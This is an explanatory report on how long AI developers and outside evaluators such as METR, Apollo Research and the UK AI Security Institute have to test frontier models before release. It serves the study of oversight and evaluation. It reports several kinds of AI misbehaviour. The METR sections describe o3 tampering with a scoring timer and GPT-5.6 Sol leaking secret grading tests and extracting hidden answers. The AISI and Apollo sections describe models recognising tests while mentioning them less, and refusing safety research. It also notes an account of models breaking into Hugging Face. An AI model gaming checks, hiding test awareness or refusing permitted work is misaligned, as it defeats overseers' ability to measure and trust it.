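# Testing time before release: how long AI developers and outside evaluators have with frontier models

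## Who tests a model before release, and which lengths of time are compared

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them, and their staff test each new model before its public release. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or planning work on a biological weapon, for bad behaviour such as deceiving users, and for weak safeguards. Some companies also let outside evaluators test the model, including nonprofits, specialist firms and government institutes. These evaluators often complain that they get too little time. Developers can reply that their own staff know the model better. Both claims depend on what counts as time, and the two sides often count it differently.

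### From training to release

Training a frontier model takes months, and the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Two checkpoints from the same model can behave quite differently, because the later stages of training teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The developer's internal team of testers can start work on checkpoints well before the model is finished. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes the internal team's work in two stages. The team first checks whether the model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that could enable severe harm. If it does, the team checks whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

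Employees may already be using the model by then, to write code or run experiments. This is called internal deployment, and it matters here because a model can cause harm before its public release. For example, it could automate AI research or copy itself outside anyone's control, two of the risks that the nonprofit evaluator METR considered when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing and without human direction.

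Outside testing comes shortly before or after the developer settles on a final version, and accounts differ on which. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside groups have tested early checkpoints since GPT-4. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often got the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Both accounts can be true, since an "early" checkpoint may be only a little older than the final one.

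The developer then publishes a system card and releases the model. The card reports the tests and safeguards, and often summarises what outside evaluators found. Some evaluators continue testing after the release.

### The outside evaluators and their terms

Five bodies come up most often in what follows.

- METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and has mostly measured what those agents can do on a computer. METR lives on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a good deal of free model access that they supply. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with a developer. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement.
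- Apollo Research tests for scheming, which means a model covertly working against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 before release and ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. It works with developers as partners and is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, a change that Apollo Research (2026) announced in January. It also offers monitoring products.
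- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests before release by agreement with companies. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote under its earlier name of AI Safety Institute, lists four areas: chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, models acting on their own, and the strength of safeguards.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, and concentrates on security risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. Christina Knight, speaking to Lawfare, traced the original institute to President Biden's executive order on AI and to a wish for research independent of the developers. OpenAI names both CAISI and AISI among the bodies it works with.
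- SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology and how readily they share it. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one the public will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, and it reports whether they did.

Companies grant this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that an evaluator therefore has "to stay on their good side", and that this dependence leads to short testing windows and limited access.

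OpenAI has its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and offers to pay them, but payment never depends on the results. According to excerpts OpenAI has published, assessors must get written approval before publishing, and the outputs of any unreleased model are confidential. This includes unreleased "versions and snapshots", so as worded, the agreements keep results from an early checkpoint confidential even after the finished model goes on sale.

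METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a version with its guardrails off, the model's raw reasoning text and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. METR understood their review as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions. However, it told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the exercise as formal oversight. SecureBio has a stricter stated policy, which lets developers point out business secrets before it publishes but gives them no authority to remove unfavourable findings. It is unclear whether SecureBio could maintain this policy under a contract requiring written approval.

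### Why testing takes time

Evaluators can quickly ask a model a list of questions and score the answers, but elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability, is slow. AISI's elicitation methods include rewording the instructions, adjusting the settings that control how varied the answers are, training the model further on the kind of task being tested, and bypassing its safeguards.

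Another method is to build a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. A language model on its own only produces text, so the scaffold runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and repeats this until the task is done. A model that can browse the web, edit files and recover from its mistakes with a good scaffold may look incapable with a poor one.

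METR (2024) gave three reasons for doing this work instead of testing the model exactly as supplied. Someone may modify the model later, for instance after stealing it. Even if nobody can modify it, a large public will try many clever prompts and tools, and no one can predict how well these will work. And an evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test.

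Elicitation can also overstate a model's abilities if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and measurement. Testers therefore have to prepare more material and finish tuning before they can start measuring. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a low score may reflect a missing ability, a refusal or a trivial mistake.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. The model reasoned well about biology but sometimes failed to fix wrong indentation in a Python script. In a set of protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining runs. SecureBio did not blame the length of its access for this. More days alone would probably not have fixed the refusals, but access to a version of the model trained without them might have. More time can partly make up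 for shallower access, and deeper access for less time, which is one reason a count of days alone can mislead.

AISI's own planning gives a rough idea of how long the work takes. It sorts tests into three tiers, and a worrying result in one tier triggers the next:

1. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. AISI has low confidence that they reach the model's highest abilities.
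2. Tests with hand-built elicitation, new attack strategies and some expert probing take one to two weeks.
3. Full expert testing, which can include studies of whether people do a task better with the model's help, can take several weeks.

AISI called the scheme a work in progress. Under it, an evaluator with a week before release has time for the first tier and perhaps its report, but not for the tests that would explain any surprise in that report.

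Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make a similar judgement in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They write that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat runs that failed. They base this on published evaluation reports, earlier research and talks with experts. They did not run an experiment that gave teams different amounts of time, so their three-week threshold is best read as informed opinion.

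### Five ways to count

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator a checkpoint on Monday 1 June and releases the model on Monday 29 June. The evaluator's two testers spend the first week getting their accounts to work and fitting their scaffold to the model, then test from 8 to 12 June. The developer then takes the checkpoint offline while it rebuilds its servers, and supplies the final version on Tuesday 23 June. The testers work on that version, send their first results on Thursday 25 June, and continue until their access ends on Friday 26 June. Each works eight hours on every day of testing.

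| Measure | What it counts | In this invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Days from the evaluator's first access to the public release | 28 days |
| Working time | Days the evaluator actually spent testing | 9 days |
| Final-version time | Days the evaluator had with the released version, or one very close to it | 4 days |
| Reaction time | Days between the evaluator's first results and the release | 4 days |
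| Tester-hours | Number of testers multiplied by the hours each worked | 144 hours |

The developer could call this a four-week evaluation, and the evaluator could complain of having just four days with the released version, both in good faith. Only 64 of the 144 tester-hours went to that version, and a weekend took up half of the reaction time. A developer that hears of a serious problem on a Thursday can still mention it in Monday's system card, but it can hardly retrain the model by then.

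SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. In those eight days, three of its experts spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model, or roughly one working day each. That figure excludes automated tests, which people have to set up and interpret but which can run unattended. Tester-hours are therefore a fair measure of expert probing but a poor one of automated testing, which may be limited by the connection to the model. Axios reported that researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. Evaluators who reach the cap can use only part of their access period.

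The measures can also conflict. To give outside evaluators a longer lead time, a developer usually has to hand over an earlier checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They warn that the model may change so much in that period that the tested version differs too much from the released one. A long lead time therefore doesn't prove that the released model was tested thoroughly. Evaluators who had little time with the final version may still have known the model well, since they may have spent weeks testing a closely related one.

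### The argument from longer acquaintance

Developers have a serious case for trusting their own staff first. The Frontier Model Forum writes, "Internal teams possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes", and holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. An internal team can follow a model through training and learn which earlier versions failed and how the developer fixed them, so it may understand a strange result better than an outsider would. The Forum adds that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their methods vary in quality. It also sees a reason to bring outsiders in late, when the model they test is representative of what people will use and their findings are less likely to be quirks of an unfinished version.

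Who can run a test also depends on equipment. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model with further training. It judged that few organisations outside the major developers had the infrastructure and skill to run such an experiment, so it ran the experiment itself and had outside assessors review the methods and results over several weeks. Their comments led to changes in the final procedure. To a developer, this is a good example of how to divide the work, but it also shows that outsiders can improve tests designed by the people who know the model best.

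Critics answer that the developers themselves decide how long outsiders get. The Forum says much the same, writing that developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A company that gives an evaluator one week cannot then cite the evaluator's limited knowledge of the model as an independent reason to prefer its own judgement. Longer access does have drawbacks, which Charnock and colleagues list as delayed releases, staff time for supervision, and the risk of leaks. They think companies can probably manage the security and staffing burdens with methods that other industries already use.

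A developer's familiarity with its model can't replace an outside evaluator's independence, because the developer has a financial stake in the release. AISI gives the absence of such conflicts of interest as a main reason for having outside evaluators, and the Forum itself accepts that a fresh team may notice assumptions that insiders overlook.

The argument from acquaintance also combines two advantages that the five measures help to separate. The first is knowledge of the model's history, along with the tools and computing power to examine the model. Developers clearly have more of this, although they can share some of it, as OpenAI did when it sent METR a guide to setting up its coding scaffold. The second is time with the version that people will use. The developer's lead may be much smaller here, because nobody can test the final version before it exists. For example, an internal team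 that has spent a year with earlier checkpoints and five days with the last one has a final-version time of five days.

Some evaluators think the debate should focus on outside access while a model is being built, rather than on the number of days before release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that a capable model with bad aims would do its harm during training or internal testing. If so, even a long testing period before release would start too late. Frontier companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

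## METR's own reports: dates of access and stated limits

METR is a good evaluator to start with because its reports and the developers' summaries of them contain enough dates to apply several of the five measures. The table covers METR's work with developers from GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the latest entry in METR's list of evaluations. A dash means the accounts discussed below give no basis for a figure.

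| Model | Date of METR's report | Lead time | Working time | Final-version time | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | About 1 week | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 April 2025 | – | Mostly 1 week | – | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | About 3 weeks | 15 days | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days | About 3 weeks | – | 6 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 15 days | About 2 weeks | 12 days, of which 7 followed a bug notice | 5 days |
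| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | At least 10 business days | Up to 10 business days | – | – |

The known lead times range from about one to four weeks. Final-version time is the most relevant measure for the model that people will use, but it is also the worst documented. METR published a log detailed enough to calculate it only for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

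### What METR does with the time

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length is measured in human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need far less time, or more.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks from three collections, mostly in software and AI research. It estimated how long each task takes a person, usually by having contractors do it, and then had the model attempt them all. Finally it fitted a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

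P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The estimate of h depends heavily on the longest tasks, because a strong model still fails those. METR has few such long tasks, so its margins of error are wide.

People then have to check the results. In the same evaluation, a monitoring program flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating. METR's staff read those 27 and confirmed 14. They also checked failed attempts for broken tasks, graded two long software projects by hand and compared scaffolds.

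Skipping such work usually makes a model look weaker than it is, so a safety test can understate the risk. METR had this problem as early as 2024, when it could not confidently put an upper bound on the abilities of OpenAI's o1-preview.

### The short evaluations of early 2025

METR is usually said to have had access to GPT-4.5 about a week before release. In its system card of 27 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) called its own safety evaluations of the model "extensive".

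For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in the same month, the figure is also a week, but it measures working time, and the lead time may have been longer. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes METR as writing that most of the reported work took place "in a single week". METR published its report on 4 April, more than a month after the release, so the date of a METR report does not always show when the testing happened.

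OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini followed in April. According to OpenAI's system card, METR's work spanned 15 days, while METR's figure is usually given as three weeks. The two figures may be consistent. Three weeks could be the lead time and 15 days the working time within it, or OpenAI may have counted business days, since 15 business days are three weeks. OpenAI gave no start or end date, so the question remains open.

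Among these evaluations, METR complained most plainly about time in the one of o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as writing that it did the work "in a relatively short time" and used only simple scaffolds. Even so, o3 did better than any other public model METR had measured, with a time horizon of about an hour and a half, and beat METR's projections from earlier trends. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, which would mean that o3's real lead was larger than the one measured.

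METR's access was also limited. According to OpenAI, METR worked on "earlier checkpoints" of both models, although OpenAI's card also states that outside assessors as a group received the final candidates. OpenAI shared only part of its internal test results. METR detected o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. In one task, which was to make a computation run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance by replacing the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short run.

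The cheating also raised the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. METR noticed no sign of it in o3's outputs, but outputs alone might not reveal it, and METR thought reliable detection would probably require reading the model's internal reasoning. More days with the same access would not have settled this. According to OpenAI's summary, METR judged more broadly that tests on a fully trained model can support only limited assurances about safety, and it suggested testing during development as well.

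### GPT-5: more days and more information

According to dates miclchen collected, METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The lead time was therefore 28 days, with 22 days before the first results and six for OpenAI to react to them. OpenAI's statement that the work "spanned 3 weeks" fits the 22 days.

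It is unclear how many of those days METR spent on the released version. OpenAI's system card labels the version that SecureBio tested "July 13", a date three days after METR began testing. If the label shows when that version was created, METR probably started on an older checkpoint.

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to be able to mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development, or to be able to survive on its own outside human control. METR added that these conclusions held with some margin, so a further improvement about as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5 would probably be safe on the same counts. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes.

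These statements are firmer than those METR made about o3. According to OpenAI, METR said the background information it received gave it "much higher confidence" than in earlier evaluations before release. OpenAI answered all of METR's key questions, and METR could see the model's reasoning in some tests. METR ran an automated monitor over 789 attempts and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But staff who read some of the transcripts found the model remarking that it was in a test, and once correctly naming the exact test.

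The background information came largely through what METR calls an assurance checklist, a set of questions about matters that an outsider cannot easily test. OpenAI's answers, in summary, included the following:

- Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities in the model.
- Training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning.
- METR's measurements fitted what OpenAI expected from the computing power used in training.
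- OpenAI knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance.

The last answer shows how such a checklist can substitute for testing time. An evaluator could spend months trying scaffolds without knowing whether a much better one exists, but the developer has probably tried many already and can report the results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the checklist raised METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading.

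METR has to trust the developer's answers, which is a weakness of the checklist. When it used a similar one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and assumed they were true. Relying on such statements may still be the best use of three weeks, but the evaluation then rests partly on the developer's word and loses some of the independence that makes outside testing valuable.

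METR had more time than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it also had the checklist and could see the model's reasoning. Nobody has separated these effects, so it is also hard to say how much the extra days contributed. In its explanation, METR cites the information it had from the checklist and the model's reasoning.

METR also explained why even four weeks came too late for some purposes. According to OpenAI, if METR had found a serious risk of the kinds it tested for, the best time to act would already have passed when it got access. Those risks arise from internal deployment and theft, so the six days of reaction time are irrelevant to them. METR proposed making such assessments before or during training, with enough margin to cover the next improvement. It also warned that models closer to dangerous levels would need much more rigorous methods, perhaps including further training to bring out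 hidden abilities. Those methods would take more time and deeper access than METR had for GPT-5.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, day by day

Three months later METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for long programming tasks. METR described the evaluation as taking place over two weeks, and its log gives these dates in November 2025:

- **Tuesday 4:** METR receives an early checkpoint.
- **Wednesday 5:** METR receives a connection to that checkpoint with visible reasoning, and sends OpenAI its checklist.
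- **Friday 7:** METR receives a second checkpoint, also with visible reasoning.
- **Monday 10:** OpenAI answers the most critical parts of the checklist.
- **Tuesday 11:** METR learns that the checkpoint of 7 November counts as the final one.
- **Wednesday 12:** METR learns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally run its tests again.
- **Friday 14:** METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report.

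OpenAI released the model on Wednesday 19 November.

The lead time was therefore 15 days. METR had the final checkpoint for 12 of them, but for the first four it did not know the checkpoint was final, and on the fifth it learned of the bug. Except for results clearly labeled as coming from an early checkpoint, everything in the published report dates from after the bug notice. The "two weeks" thus included two days of testing after the notice before the preliminary report, and seven before the release. OpenAI had five days between the preliminary report and the release to react, including a weekend.

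METR did not complain about the schedule, and it used the first week to study an earlier checkpoint. Staff reviewed the checkpoint's failed attempts and identified seven tasks as faulty, so they could allow for those faults in the final results. The checkpoint also made three of the five attempts at each of two long software projects, a program that tells people when and where to stargaze and a text-based adventure game. Every attempt at both projects failed, as GPT-5's had. So METR already knew the model fairly well when it ran its final tests.

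Several checks remained incomplete, though. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's Codex scaffold would bring out more of the model's ability than METR's own scaffold. It could not run both on exactly the same tasks, for what it called infrastructure reasons, so it had no clean comparison. In preliminary results, Codex did much worse, with a time horizon below an hour.

METR also examined the model's reasoning in only 81 transcripts, some from the early checkpoint, and drew no confident conclusions from so small a sample. It hoped to analyse the reasoning in all its main tests in future. The connection that showed the reasoning did not have zero data retention, an arrangement under which a company keeps no copy of what a customer sends. METR did not say this was why the sample was small. However, an evaluator has good reason not to send private test tasks over a connection whose operator may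 store them, because a developer could later train on them, even by accident.

METR also covered the risk of sabotage only in part. With GPT-5, it had assessed whether the model might sabotage work at its own developer. This time it considered only whether the model might have tampered with the evidence for the evaluation, partly because a convincing answer to the wider question of sabotage might need "much deeper engagement and collaboration" with OpenAI.

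METR could still reach a conclusion after so little testing of the final version, because the conclusion did not depend on a precise measurement. Its estimate of the time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a margin of error from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then tried less favourable assumptions:

| Treatment of the results | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 h 42 min |
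| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting cheating as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes together | About 5 h 15 min |

METR also projected how far OpenAI's models could improve over the next six months. Its worst case for April 2026 was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, which included an allowance of 60 days for similar models already in use inside OpenAI. It used 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. METR thought that even a model at that level would be too unreliable to speed up AI research tenfold or to keep itself running against people trying to stop it. Past models had also done worse in real work than on METR's tasks.

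The measured horizon was about a seventh of the 20-hour limit, so a rough estimate was enough, and two more weeks of testing would probably not have changed METR's conclusion. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for a model close to the limit. METR also conceded that a sudden break in the trend, from a new algorithm or a very large increase in computing power, would invalidate the projection.

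### GPT-5.6 Sol: when the measurement fails

By June 2026 that room had largely gone. METR began to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ended with three very different answers:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
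| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, because Sol cheated. It did not mention having too few days to test. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about METR's secret grading tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

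The estimates differ so much because estimating the horizon from the curve described earlier requires long tasks that the model has honestly passed or failed. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so almost no data remained to locate the point at which success falls to one half. Counting the same attempts as successes pushed that point beyond the end of METR's range. Cheating changed the estimate for Sol more than twentyfold, whereas it had changed the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by less than half.

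More time might have helped a little. METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of its tasks affect how often a model cheats, so with more days it could have closed the loopholes, reworded the instructions and rerun the tests. But METR also needs more long tasks, and it can hardly make those during a release schedule, because timing even one person on a task of more than 20 hours takes several working days. In November 2025, METR wrote that it had very few tasks of that length and was building a larger set.

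In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November study of models already on public sale, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Evaluators can test a public model for as long as they like, so this difficulty remains even without a release deadline.

METR still gave a verdict on Sol, saying it did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it reached the highest risk level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That is weaker support than METR had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where such scores only confirmed METR's own measurement. Even the lowest of the three estimates for Sol comes close to the worst case that METR had projected for April, although METR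 used a newer set of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

METR was somewhat reassured by how overt Sol's misbehaviour was. OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing what it did, and had told METR about incidents inside the company, which suggested that it would also notice worse tendencies. But a later model with fewer known incidents might only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release cannot show whether a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. More time for the same kind of evaluation would not answer the question.

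### Claude Opus 5.5: ten business days

METR's most recent evaluation before a release was of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR as one of the external evaluators that tested the model before its release on 22 September. METR had access over ten business days (METR, 2026), half of the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice.

METR called the evaluation "preliminary" and limited it to two questions, whether Claude Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It used five tasks, including a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a set of exercises in judging conceptual arguments. Tests through an outside connection can help answer the first question, but the second depends much more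 on evidence from inside the company.

METR also stated that it did not assess whether the model had any particular alignment properties, meaning whether its aims and behaviour match what its developer intends. Nor did it set out to verify that Anthropic complied with any specific threshold in its policies. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic determined that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and added that external testing was consistent with this. The statement may well be accurate, but it does not mean that METR checked the doubling threshold and found that Anthropic had stayed below it.

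### The developers' right to review

Developers saw all of METR's recent reports before the public did, which affects how much weight to give the limits stated in them. OpenAI's terms for the Sol report also applied to the 2025 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, and METR said it changed no conclusions in either case. Under both agreements, METR could publish anything based only on information or access that had since become public. OpenAI could therefore legally block only conclusions that relied on confidential material, such as its answers to the checklist.

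That material was important in the GPT-5 evaluation, but METR redacted parts of it from its report. Lucas Sato, writing for METR in an online discussion, said the redactions were details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report of 1 August, and that none of them affected METR's conclusions. Outsiders can't check this, and they would need the details of the checklist to judge how far OpenAI's answers made up for limited testing.

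Anthropic had a broader right over the Claude Opus 5.5 summary. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. For its later work inside the company, METR obtained the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

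Dates of access reveal little about how a developer builds its models. OpenAI approved a METR report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that gave a day-by-day account of access, including the bug notice. The Sol report, which METR published seven months later under the same kind of agreement, contains no dates of access.

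## System cards on government institutes, Apollo Research and other outside testers

METR publishes its own reports, but the public learns about most other outside testing from a few paragraphs in a developer's system card. Anthropic's cards give the most figures for testing time, usually one for each tester, such as "3 working days" or "a one-week window". The table lists these with the few figures for OpenAI and Google. A dash marks a missing figure.

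| Model | Release | Outside tester | Lead time | Reported length of testing or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | Google's outside testers | – | "A number of weeks" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI | 7 days | Under a week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Apollo Research | – | Under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | At least 11 days | 8 days |
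| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | – | One-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | – | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | – | One-week window for biology, one for cyber |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Trajectory Labs | – | About 74 hours |
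| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | AISI | None | No access before release |

The Gemini figure and the access date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from miclchen, who compiled a list of testing times with an AI model's help and spot-checked it. They are a little less reliable than the figures that come directly from Anthropic's cards.

AISI received an early checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. Charnock and colleagues write that AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate it. Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, mentions "fairly short notice" and a "very rapid turnaround".

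AISI's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 were probably calendar days, not working days. According to Anthropic, testing began on Thursday 13 November 2025. Eight working days would have ended on the day of the release, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's conclusions appearing in the card. Eight calendar days would have ended on 20 November, four days before the release, and included six working days. If so, AISI's testing time halved with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, from six working days to three.

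The table has no column for time with the final version because none of these sources reports it. AISI tested early snapshots of all three Claude models from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Anthropic compared the Opus 4.5 snapshot with the released model, which refused harmless requests somewhat less often and said somewhat more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage, so it expected AISI would have found none in the final version either. AISI later confirmed that its conclusions about Opus 4.6 seemed to hold for the final model.

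### What AISI could measure in three days

AISI tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for one risk, that a model working inside an AI company might sabotage AI safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues describe the method in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They put models to work as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab, gave them safety research to do, and looked for signs of deliberate sabotage. They found no confirmed sabotage in the four models they tested, but Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to do the research.

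Such a test is of little use if the model can tell the lab is fake. AISI therefore built a scaffold on top of Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents situations to test another. On harmless tasks, models struggled to distinguish the scaffold's transcripts from real sessions with Anthropic's coding product.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic printed these results from AISI's three working days:

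| What AISI measured | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Model picks out which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Model recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Model refuses safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

Opus 4.6 refused safety research tasks far less often than its predecessors. It was also better at recognising tests but mentioned them less often, which is worrying for anyone who relies on a model's remarks to judge whether it recognised a test. Anthropic found much the same in its own tests.

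AISI could learn so much in three days largely because it had already built the tests and could run them on two older models for comparison. It seems to have kept revising the tests between releases. In AISI's results in the Opus 4.5 card, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested 26.5% of the time without reasoning and 36.3% with it. Three months later, the figure for the same model was 11.4%, so AISI had probably changed its scenarios or its scaffold. The three days don't include any time spent building or revising the tests.

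AISI did not blame the limits of its testing on a lack of time in either card. It called the Opus 4.5 results "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage safety research. For Opus 4.6, it warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident that it wouldn't be caught. AISI had also tested only a limited number of scenarios and no other routes to harm.

More time would help with some of these limits. If a model sabotages a share *p* of its tasks, the chance of seeing no sabotage in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 1,000 runs without sabotage would still be compatible with a sabotage rate of about 0.3%. An evaluator with more days or more computing power can lower that bound by adding runs, and can write more scenarios. More runs would not reveal sabotage by a model that recognises every run as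 a test and behaves well because of it.

### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research had this problem with the same model. Anthropic gave it an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, then released the model on Thursday 5 February. The lead times were therefore 12 and 10 days. The working time is unknown, though miclchen reports that Apollo Research has indicated it was less than 12 days.

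In preliminary tests, Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it seemed to be in a test, which evaluators call verbalised evaluation awareness. Apollo Research judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary written with Anthropic, it told readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

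The reasoning behind that last statement is easiest to see with Bayes' rule. For a test in which the model behaves well:

odds of misalignment after the test = odds before × P(good behaviour | misaligned) / P(good behaviour | aligned)

An aligned model will almost certainly behave well in a test. If a misaligned model recognises the test and behaves well too, good behaviour hardly changes the odds that the tested model is aligned. Repeating the test does not help, because the misaligned model will behave well again. Apollo Research therefore needed time to develop different tests, and could not have solved the problem by running its existing ones for another fortnight.

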